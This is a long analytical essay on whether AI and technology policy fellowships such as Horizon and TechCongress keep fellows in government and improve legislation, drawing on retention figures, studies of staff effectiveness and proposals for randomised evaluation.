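In the first year of the programme that became Horizon, ten of the 15 fellows worked on AI, and six of those ten were clearly technically trained. Counting Jackson would make seven. Of the six, only Einstein and Katz worked in government, and the other four went to think tanks.

Most of the AI fellows had also started moving into policy before they applied. Jackson had already been a fellow on the same CSET project that hosted her in 2022. Keller had done an AAAS fellowship and then handled federal relations for the American Psychological Association. Einstein had a second master's degree in international policy, Pouget was studying technology policy at Cambridge, and O'Shaughnessy had co-chaired a subcommittee on AI policy for an engineers' association. Of the ten, only Katz and Srinivasan had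 biographies that listed no earlier study or work in policy. The fellowship may have helped the other eight a great deal, but some of them would probably have found policy jobs without it.

The biographies end with the 2022 placements, so they don't show how many of these people stayed. Einstein's later career is public, and it went very well at first. She remained at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as senior adviser for AI and ran its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, according to the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*. By October 2024, a little over two years after her fellowship began, she had become CISA's first chief AI officer.

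Lisa Einstein resigned in February 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). The foundation's biography, written after she left, doesn't name a new employer. It says she advises research at a Stanford laboratory, but Stanford FSI's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts* lists the same role as part-time work she already did while at CISA. Einstein clearly moved from a fellowship to a government job, but by March 2025 any survey of who was still at an agency would have counted her as a loss.

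A policy fellowship can be worthwhile even if the fellow later leaves policy, especially if the fellow is a senior researcher. Kiri Wagstaff has a doctorate in computer science and worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, where she applied machine learning to space exploration. She advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. By the time she gave her talk *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff 2026), she was advising Oregon State University's libraries on AI. Someone like her would lose much less research time by spending a year or so in Congress than by moving there permanently, and Kelly's office still got an adviser who knew the subject well.

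### Older fellowships

AAAS has placed scientists since 1973, so it should have the best evidence on long careers. On its alumni website, AAAS counts 4,152 former fellows and reports that 76 per cent "continued to advocate for specific policy". It also reports that 88 per cent gained lasting professional connections and 84 per cent translate scientific content to address complex problems.

None of these percentages is a retention rate, since a biology professor who writes to her senator every year could reasonably count as advocating for policy. AAAS also doesn't give a sample size or response rate. If 1,000 of the 4,152 alumni had replied, 76 per cent would be 760 people, or 18 per cent of all alumni. Those who didn't reply might advocate just as often, but alumni who still care about policy are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. AAAS's history of the programme describes alumni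 as working in academia, government, nonprofits and industry, but doesn't give the share in each.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs short research fellowships, including some in Washington. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describe the fellows' research projects but not their later careers. The second came out about two months after the summer fellowships ended, which would have been too early to learn much about those careers. GovAI names its fellows publicly, so an outsider could look them up in a few years.

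The most useful long-term figure for technologists comes from Sarah Schacht's study of three programmes that bring people into government to work on technology and innovation: Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps. Two jobs after their fellowship, 76 of 438 fellows (17 per cent) were working in government, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. The rate ranged from 16 per cent for Code for America to 20 per cent for the Presidential Innovation Fellows. About a fifth of all the fellows had become vendors to the government within two years.

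Schacht relied on LinkedIn, public résumés and what former fellows reported about themselves, because the government doesn't track them. A surprising number had no public trace within a year of finishing. If the 438 includes those people, some may have been in government without her knowing, which would put the true rate above 17 per cent. She also measured by career stage rather than by date, and people change jobs at very different speeds.

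She suggests several reasons why so few stayed. The programmes advertised themselves as a "tour of duty", which attracts people who want a break from their usual career. Government work can also be exhausting. Some fellows who wanted to stay started looking too late because they didn't know to begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. In a twelve-month fellowship, that means starting between the fourth and sixth month, when many fellows are still learning the job.

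Horizon may well do better than 17 per cent in the long run, because it helps fellows find permanent jobs and counts think tanks as well as government. But Schacht's figure is a good reason not to assume that people in policy jobs straight after a fellowship will still be in policy two jobs later.

### People who nearly became fellows

Even a perfect record of where fellows went wouldn't show what the fellowship did for them, because the programmes choose people who are likely to stay. Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon has to choose fellows who will accept government pay for the rest of their careers. That is sensible for a programme that wants to launch careers in public service, but it means a 90 per cent rate partly reflects Horizon's skill at spotting people who would have gone into policy anyway.

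One way round this is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. No AI policy fellowship seems to have published such a comparison. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes one for four American programmes, none of them a technology fellowship: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program. The study covers 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts. Finalists reached the last stage but didn't get an offer or, in some programmes, a placement.

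The researchers used public professional profiles to reconstruct up to ten years of each person's career before applying and nine years after. They then compared the change in government employment among fellows with the change among finalists, a method known as difference-in-differences. If, for example, the share in government rose from 10 to 60 per cent among fellows and from 10 to 30 per cent among finalists, the estimated effect of the fellowship would be 50 minus 20, or 30 percentage points.

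Those shares are invented, but Linos and colleagues did find a 30-point gap in the year immediately after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows and finalists were about equally likely to have a job, but finalists were more likely to work in universities (by 12 points), in professional services such as consulting and law (by 7) and elsewhere in the private sector (by 6).

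This is the best evidence that fellowships change careers, and it supports the funders' claims. It also shows why they should be careful with retention figures, because 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. If 90 per cent of a programme's fellows stay in policy, but 60 per cent of its finalists get there without it, the programme adds 30 people for every 100 fellows. A programme that gets only 27 per cent of its fellows onto congressional staff would add nearly as many, 25, if 2 per cent of its finalists got there on their own. Horizon and TechCongress could therefore have similar effects on careers despite their different headline figures.

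The result might not carry over to AI. The method removes constant differences between the groups, but not changes such as a finalist losing interest in government after a rejection. Some public sector fellowships let the agency hire a fellow directly at the end, which makes staying much easier, while Horizon's agency fellows generally have to compete for a different job. But machine learning engineers have better-paid alternatives than most finalists in these four programmes, so fewer of them might enter government without a fellowship, which would make the effect larger.

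Horizon and TechCongress know who their finalists were, so they could repeat the study with the same kind of public profiles. Splitting the results by training would show whether a fellowship changes an engineer's career more than a lawyer's.

### Alumni and the cuts of 2025

No programme seems to have published how many of its former fellows lost or left agency jobs during the cuts of 2025. There is reason to think that alumni did badly, because a fellow who had won a permanent agency job in 2024 would often still have been on probation when the cuts began. Someone still on a fellowship under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act would have kept their employer even if the agency ended the assignment. So the fellows who had moved into permanent agency jobs, as the programmes hoped, may have been the most exposed to the cuts.

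In July 2025, Horizon named CISA as one of the places its alumni had gone. CISA lost nearly 40 per cent of its staff in a year. If the 25 agency employees among the 100 invented fellows had left at the same rate, ten would have gone. If none of those ten had found another policy job, the share in policy would have fallen from 92 to 82 per cent.

Horizon's published figure couldn't show a loss like that, because losing a job doesn't undo the earlier move into it. The figure was over 90 per cent both in July 2025 and in the July 2026 call that Binghamton University reposted. The stated share of fellows who find a host did change, from 100 per cent in the 2025 advertisement to "nearly 100%" in the 2026 call. The cuts might have made agency placements harder to find, but one unmatched fellow in a cohort of 35 would be enough to explain the change.

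The cuts also closed one of the usual ways into government, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which was one of the four programmes in Linos's study. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, she discussed how dismantling it might make it harder to build an effective public workforce. Some agencies have since changed course. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* that CISA was preparing to expand hiring again by June 2026. Former fellows who left could apply, though some will have settled into other jobs by now. The executive branch's cuts did not affect alumni on congressional staff, so TechCongress probably lost fewer of its successes than programmes that place people in agencies.

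## Whether fellows and technical hires changed policy

Fellowship programmes publish far more about the jobs their fellows get than about what the fellows do in them. To judge a claim that a fellow changed policy, a reader needs to know the person's training, the task, the result, who gives the fellow credit, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Published accounts usually give the result and leave out most of the rest. The evidence is better on congressional staff in general, and on how scientists in Congress use what they know, but none of that research was designed to measure the value of technical training in AI policy.

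### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office hasn't confirmed that the fellow had any part in the bill. The Washington Examiner doesn't name the fellow or describe their training. It reports that during the placement, the offices of Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren drafted letters together about Nvidia's relationship with China. Warren later co-sponsored the bill. The Examiner says the letters came before the bill was drafted, but doesn't say whether the fellow was still in Banks's office by then.

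The Examiner also dates the bill to August 2025. Banks and Warren submitted the text on 2 September as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), so August may refer to an earlier draft or announcement. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Senate passed the defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. The House had passed its version without the act a month earlier. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

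On 6 November Banks introduced the same provisions as a separate bill (MeriTalk). An attempt to include them in the final defence package failed, and in March 2026 he was still urging Congress to pass them (Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026)). A month later he and Warren introduced another chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, it would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and give Congress 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department approved a licence for other advanced chips. Whatever the fellow contributed to the GAIN AI Act, the act had not changed export policy by the spring of 2026.

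Banks would very likely have introduced something like the GAIN AI Act without a fellow. An article that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2025) reposted calls him one of the leading China hawks in Congress and says he had already introduced several bills aimed at the Chinese Communist Party's influence. Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed the bill, and so did outside groups, as ARI's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) shows. Any of these supporters could have helped draft it.

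A technically trained fellow could still have improved the details. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the bill used performance thresholds such as memory bandwidth (how quickly a chip moves data to and from its memory) and would have covered Nvidia's H20, which President Trump had decided to let the company export. Choosing a measure like this takes the same kind of knowledge that would have helped with the 2022 chip threshold, but nobody has said publicly who chose it.

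The main objections to the bill were economic, and a chip designer could not have answered them. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that there was no shortage of AI chips for American customers, so the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the chips would probably become less valuable because foreign buyers would know that an American customer could take over any deal they negotiated. Mittelsteadt wants economists to answer this kind of question.

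### The CHIPS and Science Act

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes several provisions on AI research, in August 2022. Henneberry's article about engineers and scientists in Congress, *S&T Fellows Make a Lasting Difference*, puts the Act's cost at $52.7 billion and calls it a huge win for the engineering community. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee's Horizon fellow had worked largely on policy "related to" the Act. The aide said the committee had since hired the fellow full-time.

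The aide's wording doesn't make clear whether the fellow helped write the law. The first cohort didn't start until 2022, and the Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill in June 2021, so any fellow would have arrived after much of the text was written. The fellow may have spent most of the time overseeing how agencies carried out the law. Such oversight is useful because a research programme can easily go wrong after Congress funds it, but the public record doesn't show what the fellow found or whether an agency did anything differently.

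Politico doesn't name the fellow. The only person from the 2022 cohort at that committee had studied cognitive science, so if that was the same person, this was a success for the fellowship but not for technical training in AI. The committee hired the fellow with its own money, which makes the hire better evidence than most. The law would almost certainly have passed anyway.

### Claims on the programmes' own lists

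TechCongress makes bolder claims. Its *Our impact* credits its fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, helping to draft the House antitrust report on technology companies, and issuing a House committee's recommendations for modernising Congress. It also credits them with managing the investigation into Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations, and "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The list omits the fellows' names and fields of study.

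The Uyghur law is the only item that clearly changed what the government does. But it had overwhelming support, and the House had passed an earlier version by 406 votes to 3 in 2020. A fellow may well have done the tedious work of getting two chambers to agree on one text, and laws sometimes fail because nobody does it. It is harder to see how a background in software would have helped more than one in trade law.

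Technical skill is more likely to have mattered in the antitrust report, because investigators had to understand how the companies' products worked. But Lenhart's account of the investigation shows that a whole team produced the report over 16 months. The main bills that would have restricted the companies had not passed by the end of the following Congress.

The Altman hearing is the only item about AI. A fellow who understands the subject can help a hearing by choosing better witnesses and preparing better questions. But Mittelsteadt, one of the programme's critics, used the same hearing as an example of senators deferring to technologists.

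TechCongress's founder made similar claims about the pandemic in a statement published by New America, a think tank. He said the 22 technologists it had placed since its founding had written the technology provisions of relief packages, gotten a law passed on emergency medical supplies, and revealed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wasn't accurately tracking deaths in minority communities. The last is the most convincing example of technical skill, because someone trained to work with data is more likely to notice that a dataset is wrong. He didn't say how the fellow found the problem or whether the agency fixed it.

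### A physicist's amendments

The clearest link between a named fellow and a government action on AI comes from physics. APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, reports that a congressional science fellow named Nesselrodt helped write amendments to the annual defence bill. One dealt with the risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons systems and led the Department of Defense to report to Congress. Another called for a study on reusing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Nesselrodt said he used his technical knowledge to help shape the legislation.

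This case connects a fellow in a relevant field to a specific task and result, although the credit comes from the fellow and his own professional society. The result is also modest, because the department had to write a report, which may or may not have changed how it uses AI. Other members of Congress were already interested in the subject, and in 2023 a bipartisan group had proposed a law to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. Without Nesselrodt, Congress might have asked for a similar report a year or two later, perhaps with vaguer questions.

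The plutonium amendment probably owed more to his training than the AI one did. Few congressional staff would know enough about pits to ask whether the government could reuse them. A staffer who had read a few newspaper articles could have thought to ask about AI and nuclear weapons, though a physicist might have asked for more useful information.

Praise from a host is usually more informative than praise from a programme. In *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former California legislator wrote that all eight fellows he employed from a state programme made substantial contributions to passing legislation. He chaired a committee on toxic materials, where bills required detailed scientific analysis of harm, and he considered the fellows' scientific knowledge crucial in refining them. His doctorate in astrophysics made him better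 able than most politicians to judge their work, but it probably also made him unusually willing to listen to scientists.

### When politics outweighs the science

Accomplishment lists leave out advice that an office ignored. *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on this. It draws on interviews with 58 congressional staff covering energy, natural resources and science, and a survey of 68 science and engineering fellows who had finished a year in Congress between 2015 and 2019. It separates "substantive" use of science, where an office is still forming its position, from "strategic" use, where the office wants support for a position it already holds.

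The researchers expected fellows to do more of the substantive kind, because they know more science and give an office time to explore a subject. They didn't. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the study, gives these figures:

| | Strategic use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 73% | 19% |
| Fellows | 68% | 18% |

In the same survey, 58 per cent of the fellows (about 39 people, if all 68 answered) said that other factors in a decision had outweighed the science. This is therefore a common experience for scientists in Congress, but the figure doesn't measure how often it happens, because a fellow might have had it happen once or every week.

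Fellows had an easier time with the science itself. When staff were trying to form a new position, 94 per cent said they lacked time and 76 per cent found the complexity of the science a barrier. Close to 60 per cent struggled to explain scientific information to people outside the office. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) reports that fellows met fewer barriers and brought useful contacts into their offices. They still used science in much the same way as everyone else, which the paper attributes to the structure and culture of Congress.

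The study relies on people's accounts of their own work, and two of its seven authors have worked for AAAS, which runs one of the fellowships. More importantly for AI, it covered energy and the environment, where the parties have argued for decades and most offices already have a position. Many offices have no settled position on how to test an AI model, so a fellow who arrives early could have more influence on their decisions. That advantage would shrink if AI became as partisan as climate change.

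Legislators may prefer other ways of getting expertise. The California legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* supported policy fellowships and other links with universities. But they unanimously considered independent research agencies the most effective and feasible way to get more evidence into health policy. Moran similarly calls for Congress to rebuild its own technical staff.

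### How much staff affect legislation

Fellows can change policy only if staff can, and political scientists have long disagreed about how much influence staff have. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) estimates that influence by following staffers who move between offices. If an office writes more bills after a staffer arrives, and the staffer's old office writes fewer, the staffer was probably responsible for some of the difference. The paper uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover roughly 15,000 personal staff, including about 2,800 who moved.

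Their basic model treats an office's output as a sum:

*y<sub>jt</sub>* = Σ*α<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>j</sub>* + *τ<sub>t</sub>* + *ε<sub>jt</sub>*

Here *y<sub>jt</sub>* is the number of bills from office *j* in quarter *t*, and Σ*α<sub>i</sub>* adds up the contributions of everyone working there at the time. The term *γ<sub>j</sub>* covers whatever is constant about the office, including the representative; *τ<sub>t</sub>* covers whatever affects all offices that quarter; and *ε<sub>jt</sub>* is the unexplained remainder. If the more productive half of offices writes ten more bills than the other half, and constant differences between offices account for six of them, staff account for the other four, or 40 per cent of the gap.

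Kao and Ji estimate that staff account for at least 40 per cent of the gap in bills written, and 49 per cent with this method. The share is 20 to 25 per cent for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, where committee staff and party leaders matter more, and about 40 per cent for bills that become law. Staff affect output from when they join an office until they leave, so a year is long enough for a good staffer to make a difference.

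That is encouraging for fellowships, but the study measures the importance of staff as a whole, not of any type of training. Offices with a mix of educational backgrounds and work experience were only slightly more productive. The study also counts a bill with a badly written technical definition the same as one with a good definition. The data come from the House payroll, so they presumably leave out fellows whose salaries a nonprofit pays. A fellow's work would then count as the work of the office or of colleagues.

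In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018), Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues studied how the number of years an office's legislative staff had worked in Congress related to the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which tracks how far a member's bills get and gives more weight to important ones. The average score is 1. The researchers compared each House member with the same member at other times from 1997 to 2013, so that differences in ambition or talent between members would not distort the results.

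For the average member, more experienced staff made no statistically significant difference to effectiveness (p = 0.11). Among committee chairs, however, about seven and a half more years of combined staff experience was associated with an effectiveness score one point higher, equivalent to the output of an average lawmaker. Among first-term members, five more years was associated with a score 10.7 per cent higher, with a plausible range from just above zero to 21 per cent. Members with larger staffs were not more effective overall.

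A technologist straight from industry adds nothing to this measure, because they have no years of experience in Congress. If they stayed for two years, the same estimate would imply an increase of about 4 per cent in a first-term member's score (10.7 × 2/5). So the study is a reason for programmes to care whether fellows stay in Congress, but it doesn't support hiring them for their technical knowledge. A first-term member who mainly wants to pass bills might do better to hire somebody who has already worked for another member.

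The score also leaves out amendments, which is a serious gap when judging fellows. Banks first offered the GAIN AI Act as an amendment, and Nesselrodt's main achievements were also amendments. Crosson and colleagues say that counting amendments doesn't appreciably change the general patterns, but it could completely change an individual fellow's record.

Both studies are harder to interpret because good staff may choose to work for good members. Evidence from 1995 partly avoids this problem. That year the House abolished an arrangement that had let groups of members use official resources to employ shared staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the members who led these groups then became less effective compared with their colleagues. They hadn't chosen to lose their staff, so this is fairly good evidence that staff help members make laws. It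 would support giving an office a fellow of almost any background.

None of this research compares a machine learning engineer with an equally able lawyer. The closest evidence is Akerlof's finding that scientists handled science more easily than their colleagues but used it in the same way. For AI policy, the research makes it quite plausible that a capable fellow affects how many bills an office writes, but it provides very little evidence on whether the fellow's degree makes those bills better.

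### Researchers on the government payroll

Britain's AI Security Institute hires researchers directly and has them test models, instead of lending them to politicians. This makes the effect of their work much easier to trace. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the institute's testers had found in the safeguards on their models, and changes the companies had made as a result. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

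The institute's testing is probably the best evidence in this debate that technical hires changed something because of their technical skill. A tester who finds a way to make a model give dangerous instructions can show the company exactly what went wrong, and the company can check whether a fix works. A lawyer or historian could not do this work. The companies' own testers might have found the same weaknesses eventually, but the institute found them in safeguards those testers had already examined.

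But the changes were in how companies behaved. The testing was voluntary, the companies decided what to fix, and both sides had an interest in describing the partnership as a success. The effect on government is less clear. The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models but had still not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, even though it employed some of the best-informed testers in the world. Ministers had other reasons for the delay that more technical staff would not have removed, such as the economy and relations with the United States.

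### Comparing offices with and without a fellow

A better study of fellows could compare the offices that got one with those that wanted one and didn't. By Open Philanthropy's figures, about 70 offices interested in an AAAS fellow in 2019 didn't get one. These offices are a much better comparison than Congress as a whole, because they also cared enough about science or technology to ask.

Offices that failed to get a fellow still differ from those that succeeded, because fellows choose between offers and an ambitious one will probably pick a member who is already writing AI bills. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing how much each office changed after the fellow arrived, as Linos and colleagues did with people's careers. It would be more reliable to ask each fellow to name two or three offices they would be equally happy to join, and then draw lots. Programmes might dislike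 this because they care about a good match, but a fellow with seven offers could probably name three good ones.

Congress has allowed something like this before. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a trial that randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to get help from a service connecting them with researchers or to go without. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, a later review, reports that the service affected how policymakers used research in legislation. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a randomised trial with state legislators in which one group of offices received up to 75 emails summarising evidence. Placing a full-time colleague in an office is a much bigger intervention than sending emails, so it is harder to assign randomly but also more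 likely to have a visible effect.

New laws would be a poor main outcome for the study, because Congress passes so few on AI. The GAIN AI Act failed for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of staff work. Researchers could instead collect every AI bill, amendment and set of hearing questions from both groups of offices, remove the names, and ask specialists to look for technical mistakes. They could also count how many provisions other members adopted.

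The number of fellows needed depends on the size of the effect. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

offices, where *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the normal spread among offices. A medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.5) would need 63 offices in each group. TechCongress, Horizon and the AAAS AI cohort together have about 36 fellows in Congress at a time, so they could reach that number in two years. A small effect (*d* = 0.2) would need 392 in each group, which would take about 11 years.

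To isolate technical training, the study would also need a third group of offices that get a capable lawyer or policy graduate on the same free terms. At Horizon's standard salary of $130,000, 63 of them would cost about $8.2 million for a year. Programmes could save some of that money by using the lawyers, historians and journalists they already place. The results would then have fairly clear meanings:

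| Technologist compared with no fellow | Technologist compared with lawyer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Technical training improves the office's work |
| Better | About the same | Offices benefit from an extra capable worker |
| About the same | About the same | One fellow makes little difference, or offices without one found help elsewhere |
| About the same | Worse | The lawyer is more useful for this work |

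If the technologists' offices made fewer technical mistakes but produced no more bills, that would be good evidence for the advisers' argument about policies that fail on detail. If they produced more bills with just as many mistakes, Lenhart's view that Congress mainly needs more staff would look stronger. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, especially in a small study. An office without a TechCongress fellow might get one from Horizon, or copy a good definition from another office, and either would hide a real effect.

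Researchers could start by studying past cohorts, before anyone agrees to draw lots. TechCongress already publishes the offices its fellows join, most recently in its 2026 list, and the text of bills and amendments is public. Researchers would mainly need the names of offices whose offers fellows turned down, which the programmes could share in confidence.
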